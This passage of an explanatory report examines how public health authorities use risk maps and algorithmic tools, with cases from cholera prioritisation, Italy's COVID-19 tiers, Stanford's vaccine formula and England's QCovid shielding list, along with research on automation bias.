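# Decision-support and decision-making AI in public health: human accountability and the role of the tool

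## What does a decision-support tool do, and what is left for officials to decide?

Public health authorities make decisions for whole populations and areas, such as which districts get a vaccination campaign, where to spray against mosquitoes and when to open extra hospital beds. Many now use software that forecasts outbreaks, maps disease risk or ranks places for action. Some of these tools use machine learning, and others are spreadsheets that add up scores. Both raise the problem of who has decided what, but a spreadsheet's workings are easier to examine.

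A decision-support tool is software that provides information or recommendations, while an authorised person decides what to do. A decision-making system is software whose output takes effect without a person deciding on the individual case. The same program can be either, depending on how the authority uses its output. The output is often a risk map, which shades or flags areas by their estimated present or future disease risk. The responsible official is the named person with the legal authority to make the decision and the duty to explain it.

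### A hundred districts and twenty teams

Suppose a health authority has 100 districts and 20 response teams, each able to cover one district. Outbreaks will occur in 20 districts this season, but nobody yet knows which. The authority's risk map flags 20 districts as high risk. Twelve of them have outbreaks and 8 do not, so the other 8 outbreaks occur among the 80 districts the map did not flag.

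| | Outbreak | No outbreak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The map is fairly good. Twenty teams sent out at random would reach 4 of the outbreaks on average, while teams that follow the map reach 12. A flagged district has a 60% chance of an outbreak, and an unflagged one has a 10% chance. But the map is wrong about 16 districts, and with only 20 teams, each team sent to a flagged district without an outbreak is one fewer for a district whose outbreak the map missed.

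The model gives each district an estimate on a continuous scale, and somebody chose the threshold, the value at which an estimate becomes a category such as "high risk". They set it between the 20th and 21st districts because the authority has 20 teams. With 30 teams, ten more districts would have been labelled "high risk" with no change in their water, mosquitoes or case counts. A minister who sees that the 21st district is "not high risk" may think the label describes only disease, when it also depends on the authority's staffing budget.

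### From case reports to a team on the road

Cholera planning is a good real-world example because the whole method is public. The Global Task Force on Cholera Control (GTFCC), an international body that helps affected countries plan, describes it in *Identification of Priority Areas for Multisectoral Interventions (PAMIs) for cholera control* (2023). Countries score their districts, or other planning areas, and choose which ones a national cholera plan will target.

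Surveillance staff first compile each area's weekly suspected cases, deaths and test results, plus yearly population, over the last five to fifteen years. Forecasting models often add covariates, which are other variables that help to predict disease, such as rainfall. Surveillance staff and analysts make the choices at this stage, which are mostly technical but can still harm people. A clinic that sent no reports looks the same in the data as a clinic with no cholera, so GTFCC tells analysts to check which zeros are real. If only a few areas lack data for a year, it recommends leaving them out of the score and having people assess them separately. Sometimes the data aren't available. For *Assessing policy readiness for climate-informed infectious disease early warning systems in Vietnam*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 policy documents and interviewed 12 stakeholders, one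 of whom said that disease risk assessment there relies mainly on case data. Mosquito, laboratory and weather data were very limited and did not arrive in real time.

The next step is the estimate, which the cholera index makes by adding up scores for four indicators: incidence, mortality, persistence (the share of weeks with at least one suspected case) and the share of tests that come back positive. Each indicator is scored from 0 to 3. For incidence, an area with no cases gets 0, an area below the median of affected areas gets 1, an area from the median up to the 80th percentile gets 2, and anything higher gets 3. Where testing is patchy, the method uses a cruder test indicator and caps it at 2 points so that weak data count for less, which is a technical reason. The equal weighting of the rest is harder to call technical, because a modeller who cared most about deaths would build a different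 index from the same data. In this index, a top score for mortality counts as much as a top score for persistence, and two areas above the 80th percentile for mortality both get 3 points even if one has ten times the death rate of the other.

The modeller also chooses what to estimate, and can easily do so before consulting any officials. For *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) built a prototype overdose risk map for Pennsylvania and showed it to 11 officials from three local health departments. The map used a model trained on the prescription records of over 5 million patients. The officials liked much of what they saw, but they doubted that the model and its data would keep up with the epidemic in their own areas. They had reason to doubt this, because a growing share of opioid deaths came from synthetic opioids, contaminated street drugs and mixtures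 with stimulants, which a prescription database is less likely to capture.

The next step is to set the threshold, which clearly involves a value judgement. GTFCC leaves this to a workshop of national and local stakeholders, who weigh feasibility (how many areas and people the plan could serve) against potential impact (what share of past cases and deaths those areas hold). It also asks for written reasons. In Vietnam, by contrast, the health ministry sets outbreak-warning thresholds by circular.

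Kenya shows how much the workshop can matter. Kiama, Okunga and colleagues report in *Mapping of cholera Priority Areas for Multisectoral Interventions (PAMIs)* that stakeholders there chose a threshold that took in 78 sub-counties, and that 29 more were added because of local vulnerability, for a total of 107. More than a quarter of the list was therefore added by a route that GTFCC describes as exceptional. Areas can be added this way, but GTFCC advises against removing any area that scored above the threshold, for any reason. This is a sensible guard against politicians removing districts that vote against them, but it also means that once the workshop has agreed on a threshold, a score above it is enough to put an area on the list. A later set of questions and answers, GTFCC (2024), calls the exercise "a decision-making step performed to inform intervention planning", which is a fairly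 accurate description because the exercise both makes decisions and supports later ones.

The analyst turns scores into map categories, and this involves more than drafting. A two-colour map of the 100 districts can show the 20th and the 21st in different colours even though their estimates may be nearly the same.

A flag on an area leaves open what anyone should do there, so it is not yet a recommendation. Programme staff decide what to do, using technical knowledge and judgement about what is worth the money. Areas on the cholera list need not all get the same package of measures. For malaria, WHO's *Subnational tailoring of malaria strategies and interventions* describes how national programmes can use local data and context to fit packages of measures to each area. WHO's *Guiding principles for prioritizing malaria interventions in resource constrained country contexts* places prioritising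 by available resources after that work. This order is good because it separates what an area needs from what the country can afford, two questions that the map with 20 flags had merged.

The decision belongs to the responsible official and is a matter of law as well as values. One person Pham and colleagues interviewed said that software of unknown accuracy may be a basis for proposing a plan but "has no legal basis". A local practitioner described being asked which official document regulates the warning. Deployment can fail even after the official decides to act. The managers and logistics staff who handle it make mostly practical choices, but they need money. Another interviewee explained that disease-control funding in Vietnam requires an outbreak to have started already, so even a good forecast may not lead to deployment.

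### Remote and poor districts

None of these steps settles whether a remote or poor district should come first. Part of that question is factual, and a better model could help answer it. Suppose a flagged district has a 60% chance of an outbreak. Because it has a hospital, an outbreak there would kill 10 people if no team were sent. An unflagged mountain district has only a 20% chance, but an outbreak there would kill 50 without a team. The expected deaths are 6 in the flagged district and 10 in the mountain district. If a team would prevent the same share of deaths in either place, it should go to the mountain district, but a map of outbreak probabilities does not show this.

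Now suppose the expected deaths are equal wherever the authority sends its team. Perhaps it owes more to people it has served badly for thirty years, or perhaps it should send the team where it will arrive soonest. Case data can't settle this, so somebody has to choose and give a reason.

The cholera method shows how easily planners can overlook the point. GTFCC lists hard-to-access populations among its vulnerability factors, but it advises stakeholders to weigh those factors only for areas where the index is unreliable. In its report template, GTFCC asks them to justify their belief that the index underestimates the area's priority. The method therefore treats remoteness as a sign of undercounted cholera, not as a reason in itself to help. This is a policy choice that people made, though it may well be the correct one for a cholera plan.

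### The modeller, the manager and the minister

At least three people are involved between the data and the teams. The modeller builds the estimate, the programme manager reads the map and turns it into a proposal, and the official or minister signs it. *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* (Campbell, 2026), a viewpoint article about the United States, divides the work similarly. Developers document the model's limits and test it across population groups, health agencies validate and monitor it, and elected officials learn enough about its limits to keep using their own judgement. In the article's illustrative case, data scientists forecast hospital bed needs two to four weeks ahead, epidemiologists review every forecast before it goes out, and the governor's office receives the results in a daily report.

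Campbell also points out that in a large or visible emergency, the decision tends to move up to officials such as governors, because they hold the legal powers and will answer politically for the outcome. They often have no training in public health, so the person with the most authority may know the least about how a recommendation was reached. In the 100-district example, the modeller knows that the 20th and 21st districts are almost tied, and the manager knows that the road to one of the flagged districts washes out in the rains. The minister gets a list of 20 districts. Unless the modeller and the manager pass on what they know, she will be approving choices that she can't see from the list.

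### How much the software does by itself

Engineers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to people. The standard reference is Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who offered a framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate and to what extent, and who observed that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. SKYbrary, an aviation-safety site, carries a scale of this kind for air traffic control. It begins with a computer that gives no help and passes through one that recommends a single course, one that carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and one that allows a limited time for a veto. Further up, the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. For health authorities four degrees are enough:

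- The tool informs. The map shades all 100 districts by estimated risk, and the manager works out where the teams should go.
- The tool recommends. It produces a list of 20 districts with a team for each, and nobody leaves until the official signs.
- The tool acts unless a person objects. The list goes to the transport office on Friday, and the vehicles leave on Monday unless somebody stops them.
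- The tool acts alone. The software issues the dispatch orders, and the official hears about them later or not at all.

The line between a decision-support tool and a decision-making system falls between recommending and acting unless a person objects. One could reply that an official who reads Friday's list and lets it run has made a choice. Perhaps she has, but the vehicles would leave just the same if she were on holiday. (A pre-agreed trigger, a rule adopted in advance that a stated reading leads to a stated action, can look similar from outside, though there people did choose the rule.)

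One objection to the scale, in the National Academies' *Ensuring human control over AI infused systems*, is that it assumes more automation always means less human control. A driver who chooses when to use automatic parking, for example, has a good deal of both. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the framework predicts much about how people perform with complex systems. Both points seem fair, but this report uses the scale only to record whether anything happens when nobody makes a choice. The scale doesn't measure how carefully an official reads the list before signing. Campbell holds that AI in public health emergencies should only ever support decisions, but this is a rule for authorities to follow rather than a finding about what they do.

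### Names for the mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output too readily and to discount contrary evidence or not look for it. A programme manager shows this bias if she approves all 20 of a tool's flags without opening the district reports, even if every flag is right, because the fault is in how she reached the decision.

A commission error is acting on wrong output. Suppose a clerk enters one district's reports twice, and the double count pushes the district over the threshold. If officials send a team there even though the district health officer has written that the wards are empty, they make a commission error caused by automation bias. Without the officer's letter, it would still be a commission error, but it would be hard to blame anyone, since a 60% chance of an outbreak is a decent reason to send a team.

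An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no warning. For example, a nurse in an unflagged district phones about a run of watery diarrhoea, and the manager files the call without acting because the map doesn't flag the district. It is one of the 8 districts with outbreaks that the map missed. This habit is easy to fall into because 72 of the 80 unflagged districts have no outbreak, so a manager who ignores them all is right nine times in ten. Campbell's illustrative case includes a check against this error. When a more severe influenza strain appears and the model underestimates hospital demand, human reviewers notice within 48 hours. The case illustrates the reviewers' purpose, but it is invented and can't show how often real reviewers would notice.

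Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject automated output that would have improved their decision. The minister remembers last year's false alarm, ignores the map and sends the teams to the 20 districts that had the most cases last year. They encounter 7 outbreaks there, instead of the 12 they would have encountered by following the map.

An override is any decision that departs from the tool's output, and it need not be a mistake. If the manager moves one team from a wrongly flagged district to a missed one, the teams reach one more outbreak, for a total of 13. But nobody can tell on the day whether an override will help. A manager who swaps a flagged district for an unflagged one at random trades a 60% chance of an outbreak for a 10% chance, so the teams reach half an outbreak fewer per swap on average. For districts close to the threshold, the difference is likely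 to be much smaller, and a phone call from a nurse can easily outweigh it.

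## Why are decision-support tools mistaken for decision-makers?

People can be wrong about a tool's role in two opposite ways. They may think an official decided when the official only signed off on the tool's output. In the example with 100 districts, the public would make this error if the minister signed whatever list reached her desk and then called it "my decision". People may also think the tool decided when it only applied a rule that people had written. The public would make this error if the minister told the 21st district that the computer had left it out, when in fact the authority had drawn the line after the 20th district because it had 20 teams.

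A signature is poor evidence about the first error, because an official who studied every district and agreed with all 20 flags leaves the same signature as one who never opened the file. A better test is whether anything the official could have learned that week would have changed the list. Checking for the second error requires finding out who chose the data, the weights, the threshold and the consequence of crossing it. Both errors can affect the same list, when people write a bad rule and then nobody checks its results.

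### How a flag becomes a decision

Some tools use categories that name an action, such as "spray" and "don't spray", or that trigger one by law, such as a colour that requires restaurants to close. Unlike a "high risk" flag, these labels leave no step between the estimate and the measure, so an official who wants to do something else has to argue against the label.

Defaults also make it easy to treat a tool's output as a decision. When Friday's list takes effect on Monday unless somebody objects, letting it stand is easier than objecting. Objecting is harder still for a manager who can't gather fresh evidence on 100 districts in one weekend. The map may also be the only source that covers all of them, so she has to weigh one nurse's phone call against a complete ranking.

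Funding rules can also turn a tool's output into the decision. If a donor pays only for teams in districts the map flags, the official is free to override the map but can't pay to send teams elsewhere. Vietnam's funding rule works against forecasts in a similar way, because officials act on the reading that releases the money.

Fear of blame can also lead a manager to follow the tool against better evidence. Suppose the nurse's call raises the estimated chance of an outbreak in her unflagged district from 10% to 70%, while a flagged district stands at 60%. Sending a team to the nurse's district is the better choice, but there is a 60% chance that the flagged district will have an outbreak with no team there, and everyone will see that the map had flagged it. If the manager follows the map and the nurse's district has the outbreak, the manager can say that the map had not flagged it. Following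 the map therefore protects the manager from blame, even though it is worse for the population. Experiments are needed to show how often real officials choose the map for this reason.

All of these help a tool to settle matters in practice, but when people made the decision, the belief that the tool did comes more from wording. In Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021), the presenter described Tiberius, a platform that the US health department built with the data company Palantir, as software that would "determine which states should get how much vaccine". Somebody had to choose the formula for dividing the vaccine between states, but a listener would hardly guess that from the description. The presenter complained that the public didn't know what data went into the choice.

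### Lombardy's week in the red tier

In the winter of 2020–21, Italy sorted its regions into coloured tiers, with the strictest COVID-19 restrictions in red and milder ones in orange and yellow. The national government wrote the rules, and each week the regions sent case data to the Istituto Superiore di Sanità (ISS), the national health institute. If the checks found no problem, technical staff produced a standard report and a national steering group discussed it, according to SaronnoNews' *Il documento dell’ISS che attribuisce alla Regione l’errore sulla zona rossa* (2021). The health minister, Roberto Speranza, then signed an order for each region that changed tier. Blitz Quotidiano's *Rt regioni e zone* describes him as acting on the group's data and advice.

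Rt, the average number of people each infected person infects, mattered a great deal in the report. An epidemic grows when Rt is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. On 8 January 2021 Lombardy's Rt was 1.27, tied with Molise's as the highest in the country. Espansione TV's *Definite le fasce di colore regionali* (2021) explained that this figure indicated red, but that the region was classified as orange because the monitoring weighed Rt with 20 other indicators. The system was less mechanical at that point than its critics later suggested.

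A week later the ministry drafted an order placing Lombardy in the red tier. Regione Lombardia (2021) objected in writing that weekly cases had fallen by 1.8%, from 13,721 to 13,469 in the week of 4–10 January, and disputed the basis of the Rt figure. The minister therefore had some evidence against the Rt figure, but it was weak, because a count of positive tests also depends on how many people get tested. The red tier took effect on Sunday 17 January (La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, *La Lombardia torna arancione ma resta rossa di rabbia*).

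On 20 January the region's usual weekly update also changed the previous week's figures. The ISS said that Lombardy had altered the number of patients with symptoms, which the institute uses to calculate Rt (VareseNews, 2021). The new order gave a recalculated Rt of 0.88 for 30 December, 18 days before the red tier began (VareseNews, 2021). The region moved to orange on 24 January, after seven days in red. *Il documento dell'ISS che attribuisce alla Regione l'errore sulla zona rossa* (Bassani, 2021) quotes the institute as saying that Lombardy was still at "high" risk, but that its transmission now fitted scenario 1, the mildest.

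The two sides have never agreed on who made the mistake. The ISS and the ministry called the new data a correction by the region, and the ISS added that it had run the same weekly process with every region for 37 weeks. Attilio Fontana, Lombardy's president, denied that the region had corrected anything. According to Affaritaliani's *Errore algoritmo ISS cronostoria*, he maintained that the region had added data at the institute's request to get around an error in the health ministry's algorithm. He continued a court challenge and extended it to the documents that mentioned a correction.

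Blitz Quotidiano quotes an email in which the region asks for a new Rt estimate after a revision of the "clinical status" field and says the revision followed technical discussions with the institute. This counts against Fontana's claim that the region changed nothing, but it is compatible with his claim that the institute prompted the change. It doesn't show whether the region had first filled in the field badly or the software had mishandled it.

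The national government had set the rule, and the minister could have departed from the classification, at least in the sense that nothing took effect without his signature. But his actions suggest that the classification settled the matter. He put Lombardy in red over its written objection, then moved it to orange a week later when the Rt estimate changed. This isn't proof, because a minister who weighed everything would also take a corrected Rt seriously. But the dispute afterwards was nearly all about who had got the estimate wrong, with the government blaming the region's data and the region blaming the government's algorithm. Hardly anyone asked whether a minister should close a region of ten million people on an estimate that could change so much when one data field changed.

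### Stanford's vaccine list

The clearest case of people blaming a tool for a rule they had set themselves comes from a hospital system, not a health authority. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California had 5,000 doses for its first round of COVID-19 vaccination. Only seven went to its more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training). Many residents treated COVID-19 patients daily, while some senior doctors on the list had worked from home since March. The residents protested on 18 December. Tim Morrison, a Stanford manager, told them "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020).

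The algorithm was a points formula. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) describes a score from 0 to 3.48 that accounted for age, the prevalence of COVID-19 and state health department guidelines. The formula favoured staff who were over 65 or under 25, and most residents are between those ages. Residents also rotate between units, which left them with no assigned location and therefore no points for location, according to an email cited in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020).

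Ross and Brodwin (2020) stress in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* that the algorithm did not use machine learning. People wrote the instructions and the software carried them out. The mistaken belief that it used machine learning has nevertheless outlasted the news coverage. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, describes the tool as a rules-based formula but lists its technique as machine learning on the same page.

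The points reflected a choice about whether to use the vaccine to prevent deaths, which favours older staff, or to prevent infections, which favours staff who meet infected patients. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, later explained that different weights would put different groups at the back of the queue. Both aims are defensible, but the formula was poorly suited even to preventing deaths, because a 68-year-old who sees patients by video is unlikely to catch the virus at work.

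The threshold made the problem worse. As with the 20 response teams, supply determined it. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that most residents and fellows (doctors in specialist training) fell within the first 10,000 doses. The ranking therefore looked tolerable over two rounds, but Stanford had only 5,000 doses, enough for one round, and its leaders hadn't noticed that almost no residents or fellows fell within the first 5,000.

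Anyone could have seen this by reading the list before its release or sorting it by job title. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have asked staff to enter their job, age and level of training and checked the results. There are two accounts of why nobody stopped it. In a letter quoted in Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020), the chief residents wrote that leaders had identified the error on the Tuesday and decided not to revise the list before Friday. Sehgal declined to say whether leaders had known. He said the first lists were "intended for review and they became published and interpreted as final", and that staff began to correct this on Thursday morning.

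In both accounts, the software did only what people had told it to do, but the accounts differ on what went wrong. If Sehgal is right, the review never took place, so the software's draft did settle the matter that week. If the residents are right, managers knew about the fault and chose to go ahead, and "the algorithm" was an excuse.

Stanford's managers had set the rule and could depart from it. Within days they did, dropping the formula and asking departments to name the staff at highest risk. By the Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine. The algorithm was blamed first, but the leaders then apologized and took "complete responsibility". Karen Hao, who covered the case for *MIT Technology Review*, told Marketplace that people who blamed the algorithm had overlooked the fact that the leaders had put their own priorities into code. An anonymous neurology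 resident wrote in an email to the US broadcaster NPR that people had reviewed the results several times, and that whoever approved them was responsible.

### QCovid and the shielding list

In England, a tool did act by itself, under a rule that a named official had agreed. Since the start of the pandemic, the National Health Service (NHS) had kept a Shielded Patient List of people it considered clinically extremely vulnerable to COVID-19. The government advised them to shield, meaning stay at home as far as possible. People got onto the list because of a medical condition or a clinician's judgement. Then researchers led by the University of Oxford built QCovid, a model that uses age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index (BMI), deprivation and a range of illnesses to estimate a person's risk of catching the virus and dying of it.

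In February 2021 NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national data systems, applied the model to central patient records. According to NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment*, England's Chief Medical Officer consulted senior clinicians and adopted two thresholds. These were an absolute risk of 0.5%, or 5 deaths per 1,000 people with the same characteristics, and a relative risk of 10, or ten times the risk of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors. The clinicians had found that most of the people in the Oxford research who died would have scored at or above these levels, which put them in roughly the top 2% of the population.

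Software then added patients to the list without a clinician having to approve them first. NHS England's letter to hospital clinicians, *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk* (2021), explained that NHS Digital would add patients directly "to act as quickly as possible". *Covid-19* (Wise, 2021) reported that the announcement covered 1.7 million additions, including about 820,000 people aged 19 to 69 who gained priority for vaccination. The Office for National Statistics later put the number identified by the assessment at 1.5 million, on top of 2.2 million already on the list.

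QCovid was a decision-making system when it was used to add people to the shielding list, though not for shielding itself, which was voluntary. The same model also ran inside a separate decision-support tool, into which clinicians typed one patient's details during a conversation about risk. The Department of Health and Social Care's transparency record, *QCovid algorithm* (2022), covers both uses and states that the tool is there "to aid decision making, not to make automated decisions by itself". That is a fair description of the clinicians' version, but a reader who applied it to QCovid in general would think that a doctor had considered each of the 1.5 million people added to the list.

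The automatic step overestimated some patients' risk. If a record lacked a patient's ethnicity, the software used the ethnicity with the highest risk, and if it lacked a BMI, the software used 31, which is in the obese range. The department had chosen to overestimate risk so that nobody at high risk would miss an early vaccine. NHS Digital told Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners (GPs), that about 430,000 patients had at least one such value, though it thought a single one was very unlikely to put anybody over the threshold. In other cases, the software treated a history of gestational diabetes, which develops in pregnancy and usually goes away, as ordinary diabetes. Pulse reported that healthy young women then got letters advising them to shield.

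Clinicians could add or remove a patient at any time, and NHS Digital left out anyone whom a clinician had already taken off the list or assessed as being at low or medium risk. Clinicians could therefore override the rule, but only after the letter had gone out, and this relied on the patient or the GP noticing a problem. Some GPs blamed the centrally made list for inaccuracies and the large number of phone calls, while NHS Digital pointed to coding errors and missing data. If the letters worked as intended, the mistakes also affected people's lives. In a March survey, 24% of the people identified by the assessment said they hadn't left home in the past week, compared with 17% of those already on the list.

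Still, a patient who asked who had decided could get a clear answer. The Londonwide LMCs, committees that represent London GPs, drafted a letter for practices to send to worried patients. It explained that the Chief Medical Officer had set the threshold and that the GP records of patients above it would update automatically. The letter correctly described both the human decision and the automatic step in one sentence, which neither Rome nor Stanford did.

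### Rules agreed in advance

QCovid's threshold was a pre-agreed trigger. The Chief Medical Officer adopted a rule, and software applied it to a large population without his further approval. Italy's tiers came close to being a pre-agreed trigger, but a minister signed off at the end. Austin, Texas, had a simpler staged-alert system for COVID-19, in which average daily new hospital admissions guided the city's moves between stages. Its designers wanted to keep intensive care from overflowing while keeping the strictest measures as short as possible. Someone who cared most about preventing infections would have set the thresholds lower.

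The case for such rules is strong. A city that hasn't decided in advance when to restrict its restaurants has to decide while their owners are calling to object. Each delay looks small at that point, but if admissions double every ten days, a council that argues for ten days acts on an outbreak twice the size. A published trigger lets officials have the argument before anyone knows which district or trade it will hurt. Hospitals and businesses can also see when the threshold is near and prepare.

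Tools can also greatly speed up routine decisions. If clinicians had spent only five minutes on each of the 1.5 million people QCovid identified, they would have needed 125,000 hours, during a vaccination campaign in which a few weeks mattered.

I think a trigger moves the decision to the day somebody adopts the rule, rather than taking it away from people. This can be an improvement. A Chief Medical Officer who studies the evidence on deaths with senior clinicians and then picks a threshold has arguably made more of a decision than a tired doctor who approves the four-hundredth name of the day. But officials have to take all the care when they adopt the rule. If they adopt it casually and later tell the public that the trigger left them no choice, they have avoided deciding both when they adopted it and when it took effect.

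It is harder to decide what to do when the trigger looks wrong, as Lombardy's letter of objection shows. If a region can leave the red tier by pointing to a 1.8% fall in cases, the tiers don't commit anyone to anything, and every region will write such a letter. On that view the minister was right to hold firm. Yet on the recalculated figures Lombardy shouldn't have been in red. A trigger is useful because it is applied firmly, but applying it firmly can also close shops when the figures are wrong. No rule removes this tension, though a good one can limit the harm. Four conditions seem necessary if the rule is to remain a human decision.

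Someone with the legal power to make the decision has to adopt the rule under their own name, as the Chief Medical Officer did by agreeing to the QCovid thresholds. A threshold that an analyst typed into a script without an official's approval doesn't meet this condition, even if the number is sensible.

The adopter also has to know how often the rule will be wrong. For QCovid, NHS England told clinicians that the Office for National Statistics had validated the model and found its performance excellent on Harrell's C statistic. This is roughly the share of pairs in which the person who came to harm sooner had the higher score. It measures how well the model ranks people, but an official can't tell from it how many people a given threshold will wrongly include. The thresholds themselves are more informative. Of 1,000 people with an absolute risk of exactly 0.5%, about 5 would be expected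 to catch the virus and die over the period of the estimate, and 995 would not. That ratio is acceptable for offering an early vaccine and some voluntary advice, but it would be indefensible for confining people to their homes.

The same reasoning gives a rough formula for any trigger. If acting costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the event happens, acting is worthwhile once the probability of the event exceeds C divided by L. Suppose an extra hospital ward costs $1 million to open and would prevent $4 million of harm in a surge. The city should open it once the chance of a surge exceeds 25%. A ward opened at that threshold will turn out to be unnecessary three times out of four. An official who hasn't accepted this in advance will probably abandon the trigger after the first false alarm, like the minister who ignored the map because of last year's false alarm.

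There must also be a way to suspend the rule. Stanford's formula did not account for who was at the bedside that winter, and according to Hao the residents had no way to give feedback once it was in use. Campbell proposes that officials log their disagreements with a model so that developers can use them in retraining, which would help later but is too slow to correct an error this week. A trigger needs a named person who can halt it within a day or so, for the kinds of reasons that the rule lists in advance. Those should include errors in the input data but not the unpopularity of the measure. Under such a rule, Lombardy's complaint about the Rt figure would have led to a quick check of the data before the shops closed, while its complaint about falling cases would have had to wait for the next weekly report. The QCovid arrangement let clinicians correct individual cases, which is different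 from being able to stop the whole run when thousands of healthy women start to receive letters.

Finally, the rule needs an expiry date, because a threshold somebody chose for one epidemic can remain in force during a different one. The Department of Health and Social Care concedes in its transparency record that QCovid's absolute risks come from a period before new variants and changes in immunity, so the tool is mainly a guide to relative risk. A cut-off of 0.5% therefore meant something different by 2022. The Italian order of 8 January was to run for less than a week, so the minister had to sign again. England's shielding advice ended on 31 March 2021, about six weeks after the first QCovid additions, but the list stayed open until 30 June 2022.

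## Do public officials defer to algorithmic advice?

Officials sometimes follow wrong advice from software, but experiments so far have found little evidence that they trust software more than a person who gives the same advice. The studies come from outside public health, mainly from schools, food benefits and the military. Participants included civil servants, caseworkers and officer cadets, but none was choosing districts for a health authority, so the results apply only partly here.

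### What a fair test needs

Suppose a researcher gives 300 programme managers the file on the double-counted district, including the health officer's note that the wards are empty. One hundred managers see no flag, another hundred see a flag from the software, and the rest hear the same warning from a consultant epidemiologist. Ten managers send a team without a flag, compared with 40 when the software flags the district and 40 when the consultant does. The software and the consultant each mislead 30 managers in every hundred, so an authority would gain nothing by replacing one with the other. If only 20 managers had sent a team after the consultant's warning, the software would have misled 20 more than the consultant did, and it would be fair to say that the managers deferred to the machine.

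A test of automation bias therefore needs advice that the researcher knows is wrong, because following a flag that is right 60% of the time can be good judgement. The manager must also see contrary evidence that they could discount, such as the officer's letter. A comparison group needs to get the same advice from a human, so that the researcher can distinguish deference to machines from deference to advice in general. A group with no advice helps too, because some people make the same mistake unaided.

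The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that an official follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that the official rejects. Both are needed to judge an official's use of a tool, because someone who rejects every output has an over-reliance rate of zero. Some clinical researchers also record people's judgements before they see any advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer aids in pathology, describes a measure of how often wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement.

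The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire in which the checklist gave faulty advice. Of the pilots with an automated checklist, 75% followed it, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments. People with the computer missed events that it didn't flag (omission errors) and followed its recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them (commission errors). Neither experiment had a human adviser, so neither shows whether the participants would have followed a confident colleague just as readily.

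### The same score from an algorithm or from consultants

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) added a human adviser for comparison. Dutch participants acted as board members of a secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well she would perform. About half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The scores were 8, 6 and 4, and the teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe.

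The researchers ran the task twice with ordinary citizens, who can sit on Dutch school boards, and then with civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies. The percentages below are the shares of participants who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
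| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

An odds ratio of 1 means that participants followed the algorithm and the consultants equally often, and a ratio above 1 means that they followed the algorithm more. For the two groups of citizens combined, the ratio was 1.07, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.48. If the true ratio were 1.48, about 15% of people would follow the algorithm, compared with 10.5% who follow the consultants. The results are therefore evidence against a strong preference for the algorithm but are consistent with a modest one. The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006).

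This is good evidence about whether the source of advice matters, but weaker evidence of how often people make mistakes, because the three teachers were invented and nobody knows which was the worst. If participants believed the 95% figure, the large majority who overrode the score were arguably showing algorithm aversion, and those who overrode the consultants were showing an equally bad aversion to the consultants' advice.

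The task resembles a manager's choice among districts because both involve more candidates than places and a score that conflicts with a local account. But the board members had a written evaluation of every teacher, while a manager may have only the map for most of her districts.

Most military evidence suggests that it makes little difference whether advice comes from an AI or a human. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds, the cadets gave an answer, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They did so in 6.5% of trials with the AI and 6.1% with the analyst. In a comparison group of 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, drawn from a public survey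 of 9,000 adults in nine countries, the rates were 12.1% and 11.1%. The difference between AI and human advice was not statistically significant in either group. The researchers report significant differences between the types of advice in the full public survey, so a small preference for AI may only show up in very large samples.

The adviser's testing record made more difference to the cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Health officials should ideally treat a risk map in roughly the same way, but cadets who have seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft are otherwise a poor model for officials planning a season's campaign.

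Surveys also can't show what officials do at work. For *From Satisficing to Artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed frontline public workers who used algorithmic tools in their jobs. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and deference was rare. The interviews covered tools that people really used, which is a great advantage over surveys about invented teachers. But people who defer without noticing won't report it in an interview, and few professionals like to say they simply follow a computer's recommendations.

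### Advice that fits a stereotype

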